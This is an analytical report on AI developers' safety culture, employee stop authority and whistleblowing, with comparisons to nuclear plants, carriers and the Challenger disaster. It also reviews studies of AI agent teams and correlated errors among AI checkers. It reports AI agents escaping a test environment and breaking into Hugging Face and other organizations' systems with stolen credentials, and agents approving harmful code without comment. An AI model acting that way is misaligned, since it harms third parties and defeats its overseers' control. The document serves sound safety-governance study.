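A channel for reporting breaches is of limited use when the rule itself is flawed. Suppose an engineer thinks a test would miss a model that was hiding its abilities. If the company ran the test as its policy requires, there is no breach to report. The engineer needs a way to propose a better test and get an answer before the release, as the foremen at nuclear plant A2 could when a procedure was faulty.

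California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The EU AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules.

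Neither law lets an employee stop anything. SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, and it might not protect an engineer who discovers a danger while working on an ordinary product. A nuclear worker can take a concern to a regulator that has inspectors on site and can shut the reactor down, whereas a state attorney general who received a concern about AI would first have to find someone who understood the problem.

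### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work. In July, it revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026).

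OpenAI halted research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company acknowledged great cost and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

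OpenAI's published policy also had an effect. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the policy required. By early September, Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI had begun to roll the model out with a "critical" rating. A month may have been long enough to build the safeguards, or the company's wish to release the model may have influenced which safeguards it considered sufficient. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, but as late as August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to meet the new security standard.

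OpenAI had already paused internal access to another model that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use had exposed kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company used these failures to build new tests.

These were company decisions, and it is unclear from OpenAI's accounts whether a junior employee prompted any of them. The decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can halt work after an alarming event, but they only weakly suggest that an engineer could have halted it beforehand.

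The escape also exposes a weakness in policies that focus on release. The agents attacked Hugging Face while a model was still being tested, before any decision about releasing it. Google DeepMind's reviewers must accept the remaining risk before a model is released outside the company or put to internal uses the company considers high-risk. For most dangers, however, they don't have to judge the safeguards on a model's behavior before development continues. OpenAI's framework goes further by requiring safeguards during development for models at the "critical" level, but that level applied to Astra only after the attack.

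### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

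Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to guard some information, because a description of gaps in its monitoring could help an attacker. But an evaluator learns little if the people who know about the problems cannot discuss them freely. An outside investigation of an AI company needs the company's staff to do roughly what the radiation manager at Diablo Canyon did, which was to give visiting inspectors a list of the plant's worst problems.

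The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. OpenAI's employees lack the clear line between a mistake and an offense that sailors on a carrier had. They have an accusation about sensitive information and a denial from the people accused. Unless the company has explained more in private, employees who deal with evaluators will have to guess which disclosures are safe, and many will presumably disclose less.

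In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers warned that communications about the firings had made staff less willing to speak freely. This is the judgment of three people with a grievance, although they also knew the culture well. OpenAI could test their claim by comparing how often staff raised concerns before and after October, ideally with an outsider counting.

### Employees who doubt the models

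Concern extends beyond those three. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November article on the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies doubt their strongest unreleased models can ever be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

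OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this second point. It also makes the employees' concern harder to address, because a model withheld from the public still runs on the company's own machines.

Two dozen sources are a small share of two companies that employ thousands, and people who speak to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. The article is therefore good evidence that serious disagreement exists, but it does not show how common it is. It also does not establish that managers ignored anyone. Millstone's workers had apparently given up on their managers, but employees who talk to the press have not necessarily done so. Some may have lost the argument after a thorough internal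 debate.

### Normalization of deviance

A broader argument is that AI developers are drifting toward disaster without noticing. It is based on sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers knew from earlier flights that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. They recorded the damage openly, but with each safe return it seemed more like an acceptable part of flight.

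On the night before the launch, the forecast was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued in a teleconference that the cold might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them. People had once been expected to show that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they had no earlier flight at such temperatures to use as evidence.

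Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known fault the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers believed on the evidence in front of them that the shuttle was fit to fly, and had not deliberately gambled with the crew's lives. This makes the problem harder to prevent, because threats of punishment do little to deter people who think they are following the rules.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this drift and argue that all four are already at work in AI companies.

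| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI development, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| **Production pressure** | Repeated delays pushed NASA to launch | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| **False assurance from past success** | Each shuttle's return made the O-rings seem safer | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer |
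| **Structural secrecy** | Information about faults at Three Mile Island did not reach people who could act | Safety staff, product staff and leaders work apart and know different things |
| **Erosion of independent oversight** | Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

"Structural secrecy" can occur without anyone hiding anything. People divide up the work and pass summaries up a hierarchy, and doubts get lost along the way. This may explain the *Gettysburg* crew's unreported equipment failures better than fear of speaking up does.

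The argument about past success is also persuasive. If a dangerous fault causes a catastrophe in one release in 20, a company has about a 60 percent chance of making ten releases without one, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Its managers would be wrong to treat those ten releases as proof of safety. They would be even more mistaken if each new model were more capable than the last, since the earlier releases would have tested only less capable models.

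The historical evidence is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues chose the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and had no comparison group of organizations that avoided disaster. Suppose ten out of 1,000 hazardous organizations had a catastrophe over some period, and all ten had the four mechanisms. If 10 percent of the other 990 also had them, an organization with the mechanisms would have about a 9 percent chance of catastrophe. If 80 percent of the others had them, the chance would be about 1.2 percent, barely above the average of 1 percent. We cannot tell from the three disasters alone which percentage is closer to the truth.

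Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation, nuclear power and rail. They take this as a sign that it is part of how organizations manage risk under competition. But most airlines and nuclear plants go for decades without a catastrophe, so if mechanisms like this are everywhere, finding them in AI companies is weak evidence of how much danger those companies are in.

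Another difficulty is that deviance requires a standard. Engineers had never intended the O-rings to erode, so NASA could in principle have measured how far it had moved from that standard. AI developers began without settled standards, and they never had a strong outside regulator whose independence could weaken. Barkett and colleagues recognize this lack of standards and reply that industry practice then becomes the standard by default. This failure to set a standard may be just as dangerous as gradual decline, but someone looking for decline could miss it.

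Under Google DeepMind's framework, reviewers assessing the remaining risk of misuse may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because another model with those abilities would then add little danger. This is reasonable for one company deciding about one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

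### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, writing that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers' resignations and repeated revisions of safety policies fit their theory, but they also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether a company changes its policy in response to new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or loosens it in response to competition, which would suggest drift.

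Anthropic publishes a history of its policy, so anyone can begin this test.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Evaluations due every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| **March 2025** | A new threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs | Stricter |
| **May 2025** | More kinds of malicious insider excluded from one security standard | Looser |
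| **April 2026** | The trust may request outside review of risk reports | Stricter |

The first change superficially resembles the *Challenger* case on a smaller scale, because Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations just after finishing a round three days late. But the company disclosed the lapse and explained, correctly, that rushed tests measure a model's abilities poorly. A nuclear plant that openly corrects an unrealistic procedure is doing what it should. Anthropic's reason would be more convincing if someone outside the company had confirmed that the longer interval produced better tests.

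These four changes show no clear trend, and they leave out the February 2026 rewrite, which was too large to call simply looser or stricter. A proper test would also have to match each revision with what rivals and researchers were doing at the time.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack counts somewhat against the theory. A company deep in the normalization of deviance would have tolerated the escape, but OpenAI paused training and tightened its rules. However, the attack was public and had harmed another company. The O-ring damage was less conspicuous, as are most of the faults that an AI company would have to notice in time.

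### Known hazards

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, reaches a related conclusion from a wider set of cases. It argues that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the *Challenger*, but organizations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, so the disasters were not freak accidents. This view is more hopeful than Perrow's theory of normal accidents, because an organization can learn to act on a warning it already has.

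Their software examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators repeatedly discounted the incidents because they trusted the design. In a later case, a health care model used the cost of patients' treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but still overlooked this. The case fits the argument about known hazards poorly, because the developers had no clear warning to ignore. A right to stop work would not have helped, since they all missed the problem.

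The paper recommends senior safety posts and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. It does not support every use AI safety researchers might make of it, because it rejects the question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, on the grounds that this distracts from how people, machines and institutions interact. Barkett and colleagues, by contrast, worry that an AI failure could be too severe to recover from. Both papers can still be right that a company should answer its own engineers' warnings.

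Under Barkett and colleagues' proposal, staff could put a safety objection on record, and the company would have to answer it in writing. The objection could also go to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the schedule. A safety organization could halt a release, and those managers could not overrule it. This is closer to Diablo Canyon's rule for radiation staff than to the flight deck's rule.

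### What outsiders can see

Most disagreement inside AI companies never becomes public. When an engineer objects to a test, a manager might fix it the same afternoon, or might ignore the objection and the engineer might drop it. Nobody issues a statement in either case, so outsiders can't distinguish the two outcomes, even though they are opposite for safety. The public record consists largely of policies that companies chose to publish and quarrels they failed to contain, so it could make a company seem either better or worse than it is.

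Outside assessors have seen only a little more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most of them work from public information and released products. When a company grants deeper access, it can substantially influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions by reading its governance records and interviewing its staff. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they do not think this is feasible yet.

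An auditor with such access could track a sample of employees' ordinary concerns and record how long each took to answer, who answered it and whether anything changed. The number of concerns would be as ambiguous as the number of error reports on a hospital ward, but response times would be more informative, especially for concerns raised shortly before a release.

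## What tests on teams of AI agents show

AI agents already do much of the work inside leading AI developers. An agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files and send messages, often as part of a team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that one coding agent, Claude Code, will write over 20 percent of public code changes on the website GitHub by the end of the year. Many of a future AI leader's frontline checkers may therefore be agents, so it matters whether agents notice faults and act on them.

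Agents are also easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can run a team of agents thirty times under each rule, whereas the Berkeley researchers could not rerun a carrier with one rule changed. This allows much better comparisons than the field studies did, although the results may not apply to sailors or engineers.

### A manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent. All nine agents ran on the same model, and in the basic team the coders could not message each other.

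The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, for an average of at least $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

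The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. Srinivasan and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that did the whole job, which they used to model how a fully informed and well-intentioned decision-maker would choose. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the basic team scored 59 points lower than the single agent, but with Sonnet 4.6 it scored only about 1 point lower. The table shows how many points higher each alternative scored than the basic team.

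| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with written specification | Team with safety lead | Team with both specification and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| **Opus 4.7** | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| **Opus 4.6** | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |
| **Opus 4.1** | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |

The best Mythos Preview team scored 84 points higher than the basic team on a 100-point scale, so the basic team must have caught fewer than one in six sepsis cases. By the same reasoning, the single agent caught at most about three-quarters of the cases, so it also missed the safety target.

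### Which remedies worked

A group chat for all nine agents helped Mythos Preview a great deal and Opus 4.7 somewhat, but did little for the other three models.

Review did not reliably close the gap. A coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and the manager as sole reviewer, and also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer who can withhold approval has something like stop authority over one module, but the assembled program can still send sick patients home even if every module looks sound.

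Two other rules assigned responsibility for safety, but neither closed the gap. One required any coder with a safety concern to report it to the manager, who would decide what to do. Under the other, every coder was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, in any module.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. This brought the team up to the single agent's level or above with three models, but fell short with Opus 4.7 and made no difference with Opus 4.1. In another remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. The specification alone helped modestly and unevenly. Only the specification and the lead together reliably brought teams into the range of single-agent scores.

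The escalation rule gave coders a duty but no authority, and it failed. But a lack of authority cannot explain why the rule making everyone responsible also failed, because that rule let each coder fix faults anywhere. Unlike the coders, the safety lead was the only agent with its job, so it had no reason to assume that another agent would do it.

This partly matches the carriers, where authority moves to someone who understands the work and can act at once. However, everyone on deck has the right to halt flight operations, and that seems to work there. One possible reason is that a sailor can see a fouled deck without looking for it, while a coder has to assemble and run the whole program to see a problem. A shared duty may be enough for visible hazards, but others may need a named person to look for them, like the radiation specialists at Diablo Canyon.

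### How the researchers measured diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues thought agents in teams were leaving safety to one another. To check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Sonnet also recorded whether an agent had passed the problem to someone else or argued that it needed no fixing, and it had to support every finding with a quotation. Some agents saw the harm and approved the work without comment.

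With Mythos Preview, the basic team was less likely than the single agent to test the program, to discover harm, and to attempt a fix after discovering it. Across 1,054 runs with all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams on average. Once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The safety lead's advantage over the basic team likewise fell from 26 points to 6.

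The written specification's advantage fell only from 15 points to 14. The specification seems to have made coders more cautious within their own modules but no more likely to check the whole system. That would explain why combining it with a safety lead worked best.

This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it does not show how much of the gap that diffusion caused. Srinivasan and colleagues could randomly assign the team structures but not the agents' behavior. Sonnet also had each run's result before it read the transcripts, which may have influenced its judgments even though its instructions warned against this.

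### News recommendations and consulting

In a second task, agents built a program that picks 50 news articles to recommend. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to trade accuracy against views. With Mythos Preview, the basic team scored 3 points lower than the single agent. With the other models, it scored 12 to 17 points lower. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task but the largest on the first, so a developer cannot predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves alone or on a different task.

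Combining the specification with the lead was again the most reliable remedy, though with Opus 4.6 the team remained 8 points short. The lead alone raised scores by less than 2 points on average. Diffusion of responsibility explained little here. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes removed only 16 percent of the gap, a reduction that was not statistically significant. Something else about working in a team must have lowered the scores, but the study does not identify it.

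In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. On ethics, teams scored clearly lower than single agents with Opus 4.1 and somewhat lower with Opus 4.7. The gaps were smaller with the other models. Adding an ethics lead who had authority over the team and sat outside the ordinary chain of delegation raised the Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's.

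These results are less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues left out runs that produced no proposal, as many as 124 of 150 in one condition. If many of those were refusals, the comparison omits the single agent's most ethical behavior. The study also compared flat teams with hierarchical ones, but for Opus 4.7 the better structure depended on which clients the comparison included. This does not settle whether hierarchy helps, and *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the direct evidence as contradictory.

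All five models in the study came from Anthropic, and the tasks were artificial. More importantly, a low safety score could reflect a choice to save money, whereas a wrongly set arresting cable helps no one. A sepsis program that treats everyone would score 100 but cost $4,000 per patient, so a higher safety score may mean only that the agents became more cautious. The finding that teams often failed to test the finished program is better evidence of how well they catch mistakes.

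### Agents with different users

Srinivasan's agents all worked on the same assignment. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different person while drawing on one shared resource, and compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone. Their experiments are less directly relevant to a team under one command, but they cover models from three companies and help separate the effects of information from the effects of authority.

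In the first setting, researchers' agents shared a budget for running AI jobs that was too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Larger teams were more passive. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents ever acted in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. The lead apparently didn't need authority here, perhaps because the agents mainly lacked someone to set priorities.

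In another setting, agents competed to get software fixes into a release before a deadline. Claude teams delivered about 80 percent of the achievable value. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's priorities and added a lead, the teams delivered 97 percent, more than the coordinator did. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead. The test was small, but the result fits Weick's argument that shared premises can replace orders.

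AI personal assistants arranging group meals and trips had a different problem, which was that they often acted without seeing a request they had already been sent. In the episodes where an agent completed the order or booking, somebody had already sent it the request that mattered at least 94 percent of the time, but the agent had that message in view when it acted only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Letting only a lead agent complete the order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking an agent from completing the order until it had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed cases for Opus 5, compared with 46 percent for a plain rerun. The cruiser *Gettysburg* seems to have had a similar problem, because warnings were sent but did not reach the captain in time.

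Having the information was not always enough either. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent patients an appointment on a full calendar. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. Clearer instructions about booking and following through raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

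No single remedy worked everywhere, so a developer would have to find out whether its agents lacked priorities, information or clear instructions before choosing one.

### Deferring to the expert

HRO research recommends letting the person who knows most decide. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this. Teams of four discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. On difficult question sets, they scored 6 to 41 percent worse than their best member, even when the researchers had told them which agent was the expert.

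The agents usually recognized the expert, but they tended to compromise between its view and everyone else's. The expert's knowledge had less influence in larger teams. In earlier research, human teams generally performed about as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was.

The voting rule probably accounts for some of the difference, because an expert who convinces nobody has only one vote in four, unlike a chief on a busy carrier. The habit of compromise also helped protect teams, which performed only slightly worse when Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the work. An agent that defers more readily to experts may also defer more readily to an impostor. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related danger, that agents give a designated authority more weight than its evidence justifies.

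### Proposals to build in HRO principles

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, December 2025) proposed translating the five HRO habits into designs for coding agents. Preoccupation with failure would mean giving the largest reward only when the entire program runs. Reluctance to simplify would mean running code before committing a change. Sensitivity to operations would mean having several agents examine the critical parts of the code together, and resilience would mean having a separate agent find and correct bugs. Deference to expertise would mean letting subordinate agents disobey a head agent, through negotiation, if a task was unsafe or they lacked the tools for it.

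Xian and colleagues tested none of this. The sepsis experiment gives some support for running the whole program, which basic teams often failed to do, and for having a separate agent that can correct bugs anywhere. It gives less support for having several agents examine the code, since review did not reliably help. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) proposes giving critics a veto over a team's output and calls this a practical route to reliability. That seems too confident, since reviewers with power over single modules did poorly.

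A right to disobey is also broader than the sailor's right to halt a landing, because an agent that disobeys might do anything. A right only to stop and call a person would be closer to the carrier's rule and easier to test.

### Whether the checkers make the same mistakes

A developer can run many copies of a model, but they may all miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a small example. Claude caught all five ordinary bugs in every run, but when a function used the wrong method for estimating values between known rates, all five runs approved it. Spotting that error took specialist knowledge, so five approvals were little better evidence than one that the function was correct.

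Different models share many errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers questions about whether one statement follows from another. A panel of *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is roughly equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

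When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Human panels had the equivalent of four to six independent votes, by a rough estimate that treats the people as interchangeable. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if most people disagreed with it.

The problem persists in newer models and on questions with clearer answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17, or about 5 percent. That is more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84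 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Some proposals for reliable agents overlook the correlation between agents' errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) cites HRO theory and reports that voting among up to 13 agents reduces errors to 3.4 per million, but its main calculation assumes independent errors. The paper also gives a formula for correlated errors. With the paper's assumed error rate of 5 percent and the correlation of 0.08 it reports for different model families, that formula guarantees only that there will be no more than about 4,000 errors per million.

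Using models from different developers does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models both accept a false claim, based on their internal activity instead of their written answers. Under one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Under another method, that rate rose slightly.

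Accuracy can matter more than diversity. Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim in 0.2² + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.8 percent, of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while instead lowering each checker's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Using a different but less accurate checker could therefore let more false claims through.

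In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, fixing 26 faulty ones and breaking 5 that worked. A second copy of GPT-5.5 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs nearly as well, with 21 fixes and 6 breaks. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. AI reviewers could also be much more accurate, since each model in *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) accepted between 45 and 78 percent of the incorrect software fixes it reviewed.

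A developer might catch more errors by choosing checkers that were trained differently and giving them different information. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that models share somewhat fewer wrong answers when their training appears to differ more. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which different models approved 62.9 percent of risky proposals when they voted on the same evidence, and 22.9 percent when the evidence came from independent sources.

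Identical reactions can even make a group less coherent, because copies with the same aim can get in each other's way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road, while people's choices varied enough that they used both roads. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar waste of capacity, which shrank when agents in the same group received different inputs.

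Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be. The check therefore finds fewer of the models' shared errors as the models become more consistent.

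## Whether a single AI leader could meet the conditions

The good habits of carrier crews and air traffic controllers depend on the circumstances they work in. La Porte and Consolini reported that people in these organizations agreed on their goals and knew their technology almost completely. The organizations had enough resources to put efficiency second, and outsiders pressed them hard to avoid failure. The field studies imply three more conditions: crews rehearse constantly, small errors show up quickly, and stopping causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

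An AI developer that copied stop authority without these conditions might gain little. The table gives a rough judgment of each condition for the leading developers at the end of 2026 and for a single AI leader. The last column is partly guesswork, since no such leader exists yet.

| Condition | Leading developers today | Single AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed goals** | Weak; staff disagree about whether to go on | Probably weaker at first, if it merges rival staffs or governments |
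| **Technology known almost fully** | Not met | Not met, but more time to study each model |
| **Resources that let efficiency come second** | Plenty of money, much of it committed to growth | Better, if owners accept delay |
| **Strong outside pressure for safety** | Partial; outsiders can warn but seldom stop anything | Weaker, unless the law makes up for lost rivals |
| **Constant rehearsal** | Little public evidence of it | Possible, though the largest training runs would be fewer |
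| **Fast feedback on small errors** | Fast for crashes, slow for hidden behavior | Much the same, with fewer outside comparisons |
| **A cheap, reversible stop** | Technically easy, but expensive in a race | Cheaper for training, more expensive for a service everyone relies on |

AI developers are furthest from knowing their technology fully. Engineers can calculate the load on an arresting cable, but an AI developer has to show that a model will not do something dangerous, even in situations nobody has tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found no independent verification in the ten alignment papers it examined. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the true share of papers with independent verification is still unlikely to be above about 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations, so the researchers seem aware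 of how much is still unknown.

Feedback can also be slow. A carrier crew learns within seconds that a cable was set wrongly. By contrast, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers, who had full access, saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. One incident doesn't establish a typical delay, but two months is a long time if a new model arrives every few months.

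Rehearsal is easier to arrange. A carrier's crew sets its arresting gear hundreds of times on a busy day, but a developer starts only a few of its largest training runs in a year, and a leader that pooled everyone's computers into bigger runs might start fewer still. The leader could practice on small runs instead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests drills modeled on those for CRITIC, the system that carries urgent warnings to the American president. The drills aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes, and in its first year the system cut real delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such drills would teach staff whom to call but would be less help in recognizing a danger that nobody has seen before.

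### What a lead would buy

The main argument that a single leader could behave like an HRO is that a large lead gives it time to pause without falling behind. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still lead by nine, while one that is only two months ahead would lose its lead. Forethought applies this argument to the United States and China, saying that a bigger American lead leaves more time to pause later. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (2026) proposes a coalition with at least a temporary monopoly, partly to give it "breathing space" when AI begins to speed up its own development. Even pauses of a few months could then be very valuable.

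The heads of AI companies have described the same problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced models, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow itself down but not the others. *Safety Features* notes that Anthropic's policy already made an exception for competition in 2025, letting the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A lone project would have no such reason for an exception, so it could set one group of thresholds for pausing and keep to them.

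However, rivals are not the only source of production pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company with commitments that large has to sell a lot of AI even if it has no close rivals. A government project would have to satisfy voters and generals. Forethought warns that leaders who justify centralizing by the need to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. China might also respond by centralizing its own work and speeding up.

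A leader will also be unsure how large its lead is. If its analysts think the nearest rival is between three and twelve months behind, cautious officials will plan for three. So a lead reduces the pressure only if the people in charge believe in it and the owners let them use it up. I expect some improvement over today, but less than the phrase "no close rivals" suggests.

### What goes missing with the rivals

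OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into another company's systems led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A lone developer could and should search its records regularly, but it could not learn what to look for from a competitor's accident.

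This is an example of what Forethought fears losing. Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and competition may push them to publish safety research or build safer products. Forethought doesn't know whether these benefits outweigh the corner-cutting that competition also causes. Its analysis of a single Western project leans against the idea, while its later note on an international project tentatively favors one, with doubts about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The disagreement is partly about which alternatives are realistic, and nobody has the evidence to settle it.

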